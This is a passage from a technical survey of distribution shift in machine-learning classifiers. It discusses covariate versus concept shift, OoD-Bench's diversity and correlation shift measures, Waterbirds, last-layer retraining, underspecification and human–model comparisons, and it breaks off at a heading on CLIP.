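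In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) built a test of this kind from NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in various settings. In one of their two training domains, 400 of the 410 forest photographs show animals and the other ten show vehicles. In the test domain, only 10 of 100 forest photographs show animals. The probability of "animal" given a forest background therefore falls from 98% to 10%, while the probability of "animal" given a clear picture of a deer in a forest stays at about 100%. A classifier that saw only the background would face concept shift, but classifiers receive the whole photograph, so what they face is covariate shift. A network that fails this test has therefore failed under covariate shift, even though its mistake is usually described as relying on a spurious feature.

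The two cases differ in how fully the rest of the image determines the label. Suppose that shape in Coloured MNIST agreed with the label 99% of the time instead of 75%. When shape and colour both indicate class 1, the probability of class 1 would then be 0.999 in training and 0.917 at test. The rule would still change slightly, but the best label would not. At 100%, the rule would stay the same and only the distribution of inputs would change. In most real photographs, the rest of the image almost completely determines the label, though there are exceptions such as the blurred night images from camera traps.

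### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues wanted to know why specialised methods hardly beat ordinary training in DomainBed, and suspected that the datasets mixed two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two domains, such as pencil strokes when all the training images are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both domains but have a different relation to the label, such as the forest backgrounds. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and let z be a feature that does not determine the label. The set S contains the values of z that only one domain has, and T contains those that both have. Then

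diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over T

where the sum runs over the labels y. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. In Coloured MNIST, half the digits are red and half green in both domains, so S is empty and the diversity shift is 0. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, the probabilities of the two labels each differ by 0.8 for either colour, and the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

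For photographs nobody knows z, so Ye and colleagues estimate it. They train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the image comes from the training or test domain, and keep the eight features the network uses. They then estimate each domain's density over these features. Regions where one density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. On Coloured MNIST with agreement of 10% in training and 90% at test, the reverse of the case above, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, against a true value of 0.8. When they kept the link between colour and label unchanged and tinted the test digits blue, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of 0.

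| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from WILDS) | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

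Ye and colleagues assume that one fixed rule assigns a label to every image in both domains, which makes every shift they measure, including correlation shift, covariate shift at the level of pixels. Coloured MNIST breaks this assumption because its labels are noisy. The table therefore does not show that the main domain generalisation datasets test covariate shift while the others test concept shift. Ye and colleagues also sample the classes equally in both domains, which removes label shift before they measure anything, so the score of zero for TerraIncognita cannot show whether the mix of species differs between cameras.

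A correlation shift of zero is also less informative when diversity shift is high. Labels can be compared only where the domains overlap, so by definition the two shifts cannot add up to more than 1. TerraIncognita's diversity shift of 0.92 limits its correlation shift to 0.08, so it would have scored close to zero almost whatever its labels were like. The zero for OfficeHome is much more informative because its limit is 0.83.

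The table also misses some covariate shifts. A change in how common an invariant feature is, like smoking in the hospital example, adds nothing to either quantity. Diversity shift, as Ye and colleagues define it, is closer to covariate shift without overlap than to a generalisation of covariate shift, which is what *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls it. The theory offers the fewest guarantees when there is no overlap.

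Some of the estimates are doubtful too. The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum and has a standard error of 0.80. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, so its shift from ordinary photographs should be similar to the shift in PACS, yet its estimated diversity shift is 0.06 and that of PACS is 0.81.

### How the methods rank on each kind

Ye and colleagues then compared sixteen algorithms, including ordinary training, on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training and lost a point if it was below.

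| Method | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |

MMD matches feature distributions between domains, as CORAL does, and SagNet trains the network to ignore style. No method beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift, and Ye and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test on both. But the ranking is fragile. On PACS the error bar for ordinary training was 0.0, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points was enough to give SagNet a point there. MMD scored +2 although its average accuracy over the four datasets was 0.8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training. The positive scores of V-REx and GroupDRO come entirely from Coloured MNIST.

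Mixing the two kinds of shift did not hide a real success, at least for covariate shift without overlap. On the four diversity-shift datasets alone, the best average was 71.1%, for RSC, against 70.5% for ordinary training, which is still roughly a tie.

### Hidden variables

The label rule can change between places even if people behave in the same way everywhere, because the classifier may not observe everything that matters. Suppose a program predicts whether people will buy an ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts, and does not know the weather. Among people in shorts, 90% buy an ice cream when it is sunny and 20% when it is not. In a town where it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts, the probability of an ice cream given shorts is

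0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

In a town where the share is 20%, the same calculation gives 0.34. The best prediction for a person in shorts is "yes" in the first town and "no" in the second, so this is concept shift, even though ice cream depends on sun and shorts together in the same way in both towns.

Data from more towns may not help. If the share of sunny occasions averages 50% over the whole training set, the estimate converges to 0.55. The program will output "yes" in the cloudy town, where that answer is wrong 66% of the time. Adding the cloudy town to the training set barely changes the estimate if the town is one of hundreds. The program needs an input that indicates the town or the weather, or its training data must happen to have about the same share of sunny occasions as the town where people use it.

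Krueger and colleagues point out that the solution found by ordinary training depends on how much data comes from each domain. If all but a tiny fraction of the examples come from Coloured MNIST's two training domains, the network will learn to use colour, even if the remaining examples come from every other possible domain. To see how large the fraction has to be, suppose a share s of the data comes from the test domain and the rest comes equally from the two training domains. Colour then agrees with the label in 0.85 − 0.75s of the examples. It stops being more reliable than shape once this falls below 0.75, which happens when s exceeds about 13%. Diverse data does eventually work here because the network can use the digits' shape instead, whereas the ice cream program has nothing else to use.

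The argument applies only if the input leaves out something relevant. A sharp photograph of a coyote leaves out very little, but if the animal is only a grey smear, the mix of species at the location has the same role as the weather.

### Tables of data

Tables of facts about people usually leave out more than photographs do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five tabular datasets, drawn from the US census and from records of taxi journeys and road accidents. They found 169 pairs of training and test domains, mostly pairs of places, where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the label rule accounted for more than half of the fall. (Their introduction gives the figure as 80%.)

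To divide up the fall in performance, they reweight the data from both places towards the kinds of input that occur in both. Any difference in performance on these shared inputs must come from a change in the label rule. They attribute the rest of the fall to the change in inputs.

A classifier trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year had an accuracy of 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The label rule accounted for 89% of the difference. Liu and colleagues then added a variable recording how well each person speaks English, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, 2.1 points below California. Language ability had been a hidden variable, and including it removed most of the concept shift. A description of the place may partly substitute for a missing variable that nobody has recorded, which is one of the ideas behind *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time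 Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024).

These figures do not apply to image benchmarks. Liu and colleagues argue that strong changes in the label rule are less likely for images and text, because the pixels or words contain most of the information needed and people assign the labels by looking at them. On this view, domain generalisation would measure concept shift on census data but mostly not on photographs.

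Natural shifts in these tables were so rarely covariate that Liu and colleagues had to construct a strong one. They used only Californians and split them at age 25, with the younger group supplying 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and their method attributed none of the fall to a change in the label rule. They take this as evidence that covariate shift still severely affects existing methods. The shift is clean, and the training and test data overlap well, but the fall in accuracy overstates the classifier's failure if older people's incomes are harder to predict. They probably are, since few people under 25 earn $50,000 and predicting "no" for them is usually correct. An oracle trained on the older group would show how much of the 11.2 points a better classifier could recover.

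Dimitriadis and colleagues made similarly clean tests from 40 regression datasets. They used a search procedure to find connected regions of the inputs that were hard to predict, then trained on the data outside each region and tested on the data inside it. The process that generates the outputs stays the same. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. This fits the theory, in which an assumption about the form of the rule can make up for a lack of overlap.

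### When datasets use labels differently

Image benchmarks can still contain concept shift if different people labelled the domains. VLCS is the obvious candidate, because different teams assembled its four domains for their own purposes. Suppose a photograph shows a person sitting on a chair. One team could label it "person" and another "chair", so a classifier that had correctly learned the first team's labels would be marked wrong on the second's.

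Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, tried to measure this. In the simplest form of their metrics, covariate shift is half the total difference between the two input distributions, ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx. Concept shift is the probability that the two domains' label rules disagree about an input. It has two values, depending on whether the input comes from the training domain or the test domain, and the smaller one appears in their bound:

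test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + concept shift

"NICO++: Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization" argues that a good benchmark should have a lot of covariate shift and little concept shift, so that the test is hard but solvable. Its dataset, NICO++, has more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water and dim light. Two annotators had to agree on both the object and the setting before an image was included, so the same labelling procedure applies in every domain. Of the nine datasets the paper compares, NICO++ had the most covariate shift and the least concept shift.

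PACS and OfficeHome therefore have some concept shift by this measure, whereas OoD-Bench found no correlation shift in either. The estimation method may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues do not know the true label rules, so they train one model on each domain and count how often the two models disagree. A model trained on photographs may mislabel a sketch because it has never seen one, and this counts as a difference between the rules. Their figure for concept shift thus includes some failures under covariate shift, which it is supposed to exclude, and should be read as an upper estimate.

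### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that on many benchmarks a classifier's accuracy in the training domain predicts its accuracy in a new domain. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, with one point per classifier, the points lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This pattern gives some support to the view that better classifiers are more robust, but the line usually runs below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so the better classifiers also lose accuracy in the new domain.

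Effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, separates the two ideas:

effective robustness = accuracy in the new domain − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 60% accuracy in the new domain for classifiers that score 80% in the training domain, and 72% for those that score 90%. A classifier that scores 80% in the training domain and 65% in the new one has an effective robustness of five points. One that scores 90% and 72% has none, although it is more accurate in both domains.

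The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the line depends on the kind of shift. They tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and measured R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that a straight line explains. R² was 0.84 for the age split and 0.75 for a change between 2010 and 2017, where a change in the label rule accounted for little of the fall in accuracy. In the other six cases it was between 0.04 and 0.51. These are only two cases with a high R², and the relation is loose. A change in the label rule accounted for all of the fall when a taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá and for only 60% when an accident model moved from California to Oregon, yet R² was higher for the taxi model (0.51) than for the accident model (0.04).

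Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this pattern to criticise the benchmarks. If a benchmark penalises spurious features, classifiers that gain accuracy in training by using them should lose accuracy at test, so training and test accuracy should not show a strong positive linear correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do show one. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method removes spurious features, and that this is why ordinary training so often does best on them.

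Coloured digits show how the argument works. Take a set of classifiers that each follow colour on a random share r of the digits and shape on the rest. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, their accuracies are

training: 0.75 + 0.15r

test: 0.75 − 0.65r

Test accuracy falls by more than four points for each point gained in training, so the line slopes steeply downwards. If colour still agrees 80% of the time at test, test accuracy becomes 0.75 + 0.05r and the line slopes upwards. The classifiers rely on colour as much as before, but doing so now raises their test accuracy. Using a spurious feature lowers test accuracy only if the feature becomes less reliable than the alternative. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar condition, that the correlation must reverse or become sufficiently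 weak at test. Such changes are uncommon in existing datasets, and Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions that cause them, such as a pandemic.

This criticism explains why invariance methods gain so little on these benchmarks. But if few of the benchmarks contain a harmful reversal, reversals cannot be the main reason that classifiers do badly on them, so the low scores are harder to dismiss as evidence that classifiers are not robust to covariate shift.

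Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the rising line can be a product of averaging. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which classifiers with higher training-domain accuracy do worse, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. The average can still rise in such cases. If a better classifier gains 30 points on 40% of the images and loses five on the other 60%, it gains nine points overall. A search like this will find some groups by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for groups that are large and whose images have something in common. These benchmarks may therefore contain harmful spurious features whose effect is hidden by the average. In photographs whose content determines the label, a shift in those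 features would still be covariate shift at the level of pixels.

### Sorting the benchmarks

*Spawrious* (2023) separates benchmarks with unseen domains, such as most of DomainBed, from those with a deliberate spurious correlation but no new domain, such as CelebA and Waterbirds (photographs of birds against land or water). According to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), domain-specific features do not correlate with the classes in datasets such as VLCS. They correlate more in camera-trap datasets, where each background appears with the animals that live there.

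| Benchmark | What changes | As a test of covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digit | Clean |
| Age split of Liu and colleagues; regression splits of Dimitriadis and colleagues | The mix of ages; a missing region of inputs | Clean |
| NICO++, PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet | Setting or drawing style | Fairly clean, with little overlap in the images |
| Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO | The link between a spurious feature and the label | Covariate in pixels where the image settles the label |
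| TerraIncognita, WILDS camera traps | Scenery and the mix of species | Good for sharp images; the rule can change for ambiguous ones |
| WILDS satellite images | The year and the mix of land uses | Mixed |
| VLCS | The collection, and perhaps the labelling | Uncertain |
| Natural splits of census data | Place, along with unrecorded variables | Poor, mostly concept shift |
| Coloured MNIST | The label rule | Unsuitable |

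How cleanly a benchmark tests covariate shift is a poor guide to its difficulty. Ordinary training gets about 98% on Rotated MNIST, where most of the held-out angles lie between angles seen in training. TerraIncognita is only moderately clean, yet it has by far the largest known gap to the oracle. Differences in the mix of species could explain part of that gap, but not the mistakes on clear daylight photographs.

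## Do classifiers fail even when the training data settle the answer?

A classifier may fail at a new camera because the photographs from the old cameras didn't contain enough information to identify the right rule. The optimality theorem for ordinary training covers only cases where the training data do contain enough information. A more direct test of whether ordinary training finds the robust rule therefore needs tasks in which the data clearly meet that condition.

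Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, designed tasks in which the training data settle the answer. Each input has an invariant part, such as an animal's shape, and a spurious part, such as a background of grass or sand. The shape determines the label in every domain. Four other conditions exclude easy explanations of failure: the mix of shapes is the same in every domain, the background is independent of the shape within each class, the background takes only two values in training, and the classifier receives the two parts separately. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but a few of each stand on the other background. In the test data, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

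This is pure covariate shift, and there is overlap because cows on sand occur in training. A linear classifier that used only the shape would never make a mistake. Yet when Nagarajan and colleagues ran a version with handwritten digits, test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the link between the spurious feature and the label in training. They traced the failure to two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

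### Geometric skew

The largest-margin separator is the boundary that classifies every training example correctly and stays as far as possible from the nearest one. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, approaches this boundary if the classifier is linear, the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

For example, let s measure an animal's shape, with positive values for cows and negative values for camels, and let g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The least cow-like cow on grass in the training set has s = 0.5. There are only a few cows on sand, and the least cow-like of them has s = 2. The camels mirror these values. The boundary s = 0 is always right, but the nearest examples are only 0.5 away from it. The largest-margin separator is

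0.8s + 0.6g = 0

and its nearest examples are 1 away. Using the background moves the boundary further from the unclear cows on grass. It also moves the boundary closer to the cows on sand, but these all have clear shapes, so there is room to spare. At test, a cow on sand with s = 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier calls it a camel. It makes the same mistake for every cow on sand with s below 0.75.

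The separator would ignore the background if the training set also contained cows on sand and camels on grass with equally unclear shapes. A small group is less likely to include such hard cases, which is why the imbalance matters. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Scale the weights so that the nearest example scores 1 or −1. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the mismatched examples by shape alone, divided by the size needed to separate the whole training set by shape alone. The weight on the background then lies between

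1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

In the example r is 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, which is not very informative. But if r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit digits and small photographs grow with the number of examples, so r should be small when mismatched examples are rare. They did not explain this growth.

### Statistical skew

Even if the largest-margin separator ignores the background, training may stop long before reaching it. Suppose now that s is always +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and that the background matches the animal with probability p. There are only four kinds of example, and the largest-margin separator is s = 0. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for a loss similar to the usual one. If both weights start at zero, then after training for a time t the weights a on shape and b on background are

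a = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

b = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

In the first steps of training, all examples have similar losses, so the classifier learns to use any feature that agrees with the label on average, including the background. Once its predictions are confident, the loss and the corrections are tiny, so training for ten thousand times as long only cuts the background's relative weight to about a third.

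The classifier in the table still gets all four kinds of example right, because the weight on shape is always larger than the weight on background. It fails if the background becomes more intense at test time. It misclassifies a cow on a background of g = −5 at t = 100, but classifies it correctly by t = 10,000.

This does not contradict the theorem of Ge and colleagues, which applies only when the training loss has a minimum. When the classes are perfectly separable, doubling all the weights of a correct classifier always lowers the loss, so no minimum exists. The theorem therefore does not cover labels that leave no doubt, even though they might seem the easiest case for ordinary training.

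### The two skews in experiments

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a set in which every image appeared equally often with a matching and a mismatching spurious feature. They then duplicated matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs. Even the photograph network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust, so statistical skew is probably not the only cause.

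A feature can reduce accuracy even if it is unrelated to the label. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, regardless of the animal. When only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were green, accuracy on all-green test images was at least 20 percentage points lower. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were green. They think the network had learned to use the difference between the blue and green channels, which reverses when the tint changes.

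They also trained a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using data about people's weight, height and habits. Trained on the original data, it made no mistakes on the test set. They then selected 591 training examples in which use of public transport matched the label in all but ten cases. A classifier trained on these examples was 99.5% accurate on test cases that fitted this pattern and 57.2% accurate on those that did not.

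### Waterbirds

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The classifier must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training birds are on the matching background:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
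| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and reported both its average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups. They compared ordinary training with GroupDRO, which minimises the highest group loss, and tested each with the standard penalty on large weights and with a much stronger one.

| Training | Worst group, training images | Average, test images | Worst group, test images |
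|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| GroupDRO, standard penalty | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| GroupDRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With the standard penalty, the ordinary network classified every training image correctly but got 40% of one test group wrong. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and a 40% error rate on a group of that size lowers average accuracy by only half a point.

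Perfect training accuracy also weakens GroupDRO, because there is almost no loss left to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO needs a stronger penalty or a shorter training run, either of which stops the network from memorising the rare images. They describe GroupDRO and ordinary training as similar at standard settings. That is true of their other image dataset, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO was 17 points better even at those settings.

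The strong penalty on large weights made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. This complicates a suggestion by Nagarajan and colleagues that such a penalty should reduce statistical skew by bringing a linear classifier to the largest-margin separator faster. If the penalty stops the network from fitting all the training examples, ordinary training leaves the rare ones misclassified.

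After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for training that showed the network all four groups equally often, and 91.4% for GroupDRO. All three methods used the same photographs, so the training set contained information that ordinary training did not use. However, the two better methods also received group labels, and somebody had to know in advance that the background was a problem. In domain generalisation, the engineer may not know what will change.

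Waterbirds is therefore evidence against the claim that ordinary training finds the robust rule whenever the data contain it. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would do with more data, because although every combination of bird and background occurs in training, one occurs only 56 times.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that such networks have usually learned the right features but give them too little weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the share of birds shown against matching backgrounds, then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

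| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training data for the network in the last row contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network could still recognise the birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was not misleading.

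Deep feature reweighting keeps the features of an ordinarily trained network and fits a new last layer to a small set in which all groups are equally common. The background does not predict the label in this set, so using it would not improve the new layer's fit. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA's hair-colour task. These results are close to GroupDRO's. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most of the birds.

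The bird features might have come from pretraining on ImageNet photographs. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When both halves were perfectly predictive in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. At a weaker correlation of 99% or 95%, the networks also learned the car and truck features.

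The method's main limitation is that somebody must identify the spurious feature, label it and collect examples of every combination of class and spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data for this, and report that reusing the training images works considerably less well. They cite later work by Qiu and colleagues that avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. But the training domains must still contain some examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

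The gains are also smaller when the shift involves more than one known feature. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and versions with altered textures. Accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R rose only from 23.8% to 27.2%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

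Ordinary training often produces better features than the classifier's accuracy suggests, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found on domain generalisation benchmarks. This helps an engineer who can collect some data about the shift. But a classifier includes its last layer, so good features alone don't show that ordinary training produces a robust classifier.

### Locating the failure

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, propose a way to measure how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the last layer. They compare four error rates:

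- the network's error on the training domains;
- the lowest error on the new domain that any last layer could achieve with the same features;
- the error on the new domain of a last layer fitted to the old and new domains together;
- the network's actual error on the new domain.

Suppose these error rates are 2%, 8%, 11% and 29%. The network misclassifies 2% of examples even in familiar domains. Another 6 points arise because the features separate the classes less well in the new domain, and 3 more because no single last layer suits all the domains equally well. The remaining 18 points are avoidable, since a better last layer for all the domains exists but training did not produce it.

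Galstyan and colleagues used a coloured-digit task in which each domain has its own colour for every digit. Most methods had an error above 80% on a new domain, although their features separated the digits almost perfectly within each domain. The failure was in the last layer or in how the features lined up across domains. One method avoided it by penalising features that reveal the domain. With a strong enough penalty, the error in the new domain fell to 9%, the same as in training, but an even stronger penalty damaged the features.

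The tissue slides from WILDS gave a different result. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from the features, so no new last layer could have removed it. This part also varied a lot between training runs. Early in ordinary training, the features separated the classes in the new hospital better than they did later. The hospitals also became harder to tell apart as training continued, but Galstyan and colleagues say it is unclear whether this loss of information about the hospital made the classes harder to separate.

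They then froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a last layer on the slides. The error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks had different designs, so freezing the features may not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that a last layer fitted by ordinary training can work well at a new hospital if the features are suitable. It also suggests that retraining the last layer will not always work, because training on a few domains can discard features that a new domain requires.

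### When the data leave the answer open

In the tasks above, the training data are enough to determine the right rule, but training fails to find it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many classifiers that are equally accurate on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere.

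One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. An infectious period of 4 days with β = 0.5 gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does a period of 20 days with β = 0.3. Both fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 53% in the second. The forecast can therefore be badly wrong even though the model family here includes the true model.

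A classifier is in the same position if a spurious feature predicts the label perfectly in every training domain. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example with two features and two training domains, where either feature separates the classes without error. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature satisfies IRM's condition but misclassifies every example when that feature's relationship with the label reverses. Without training examples in which the two features indicate different classes, there is no overlap, and domain labels alone are not enough to identify which feature to trust.

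To look for underspecification in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. If the data led every network to learn the same wrong rule, all 50 should fail in much the same way. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

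| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much between ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which networks would be most accurate on the distorted images, just as accuracy at the old cameras in DomainBed was a poor predictor of accuracy at new ones.

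However, the random seed explains only a small part of the failure, most of which was common to every network. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and the standard deviation across the 50 networks was 2.4 points, so even the best network probably did only about five points better than average. Changing the seed produces only some of the classifiers that would fit the data equally well, so the experiment may understate how much their accuracy varies.

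D'Amour and colleagues also studied a medical example closer to the wildlife cameras. They trained ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, again varying only the random seed. The networks performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the new type.

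D'Amour and colleagues attribute many failures in perception tasks to a lack of overlap, which means the training data cannot distinguish the right features from the spurious ones. If so, these failures do not show a flaw in ordinary training. But ordinary training can also produce classifiers that rely on spurious features when the data do identify the right ones, as Waterbirds and the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues show. A typical benchmark score does not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

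### How well do people do?

Human performance can roughly indicate whether a photograph contains enough information to identify an object. If people recognise the object in a distorted photograph, a classifier that fails on it has room to improve.

Several studies up to about 2020 found that people were far better than networks at recognising distorted images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reported a narrower gap. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and models on new artificial distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. The best models matched or slightly exceeded human accuracy overall. People still beat most models on images turned into mosaics or disrupted by digital glitches, though the best models did about as well as people on these. Models were usually more accurate than people when part of the image was hidden or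 its brightness changed.

This is good evidence that classifiers can be robust to large changes in the input. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training on a few domains, because the best models had learned from enormous collections of images. The paper also compares the best person with the best model for each distortion, so it does not describe a typical classifier. People and models can also be equally accurate while making different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) treats the similarity of their errors as a separate question.

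The choice of test images can also favour either people or models. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next one, accuracy fell by an average of 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for computer models. Ullman and colleagues took this as a sign that people use features the models lack. But when later researchers selected the images by where a network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's.

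Human accuracy is also a poor guide to what a classifier could learn from its training set. An adult who recognises a coyote at an unfamiliar camera has spent decades seeing animals in varied light and weather, partly hidden, and in drawings. The network in the TerraIncognita test has had some general pretraining and then training on photographs from three cameras. Human success shows that the new photographs are clear enough to classify, but not that the training photographs contained enough information to learn how.

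## Has large-scale pretraining solved the problem?

One remedy for covariate shift is to train on so many kinds of image that few test images are unfamiliar. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on about 400 million captioned images, and most of the best recent domain generalisation methods start from it. On several benchmarks these methods are nearly as accurate as the oracle, though not on TerraIncognita. It is less clear whether CLIP works well on unfamiliar images or its training data already included most kinds of image.

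### How CLIP learns

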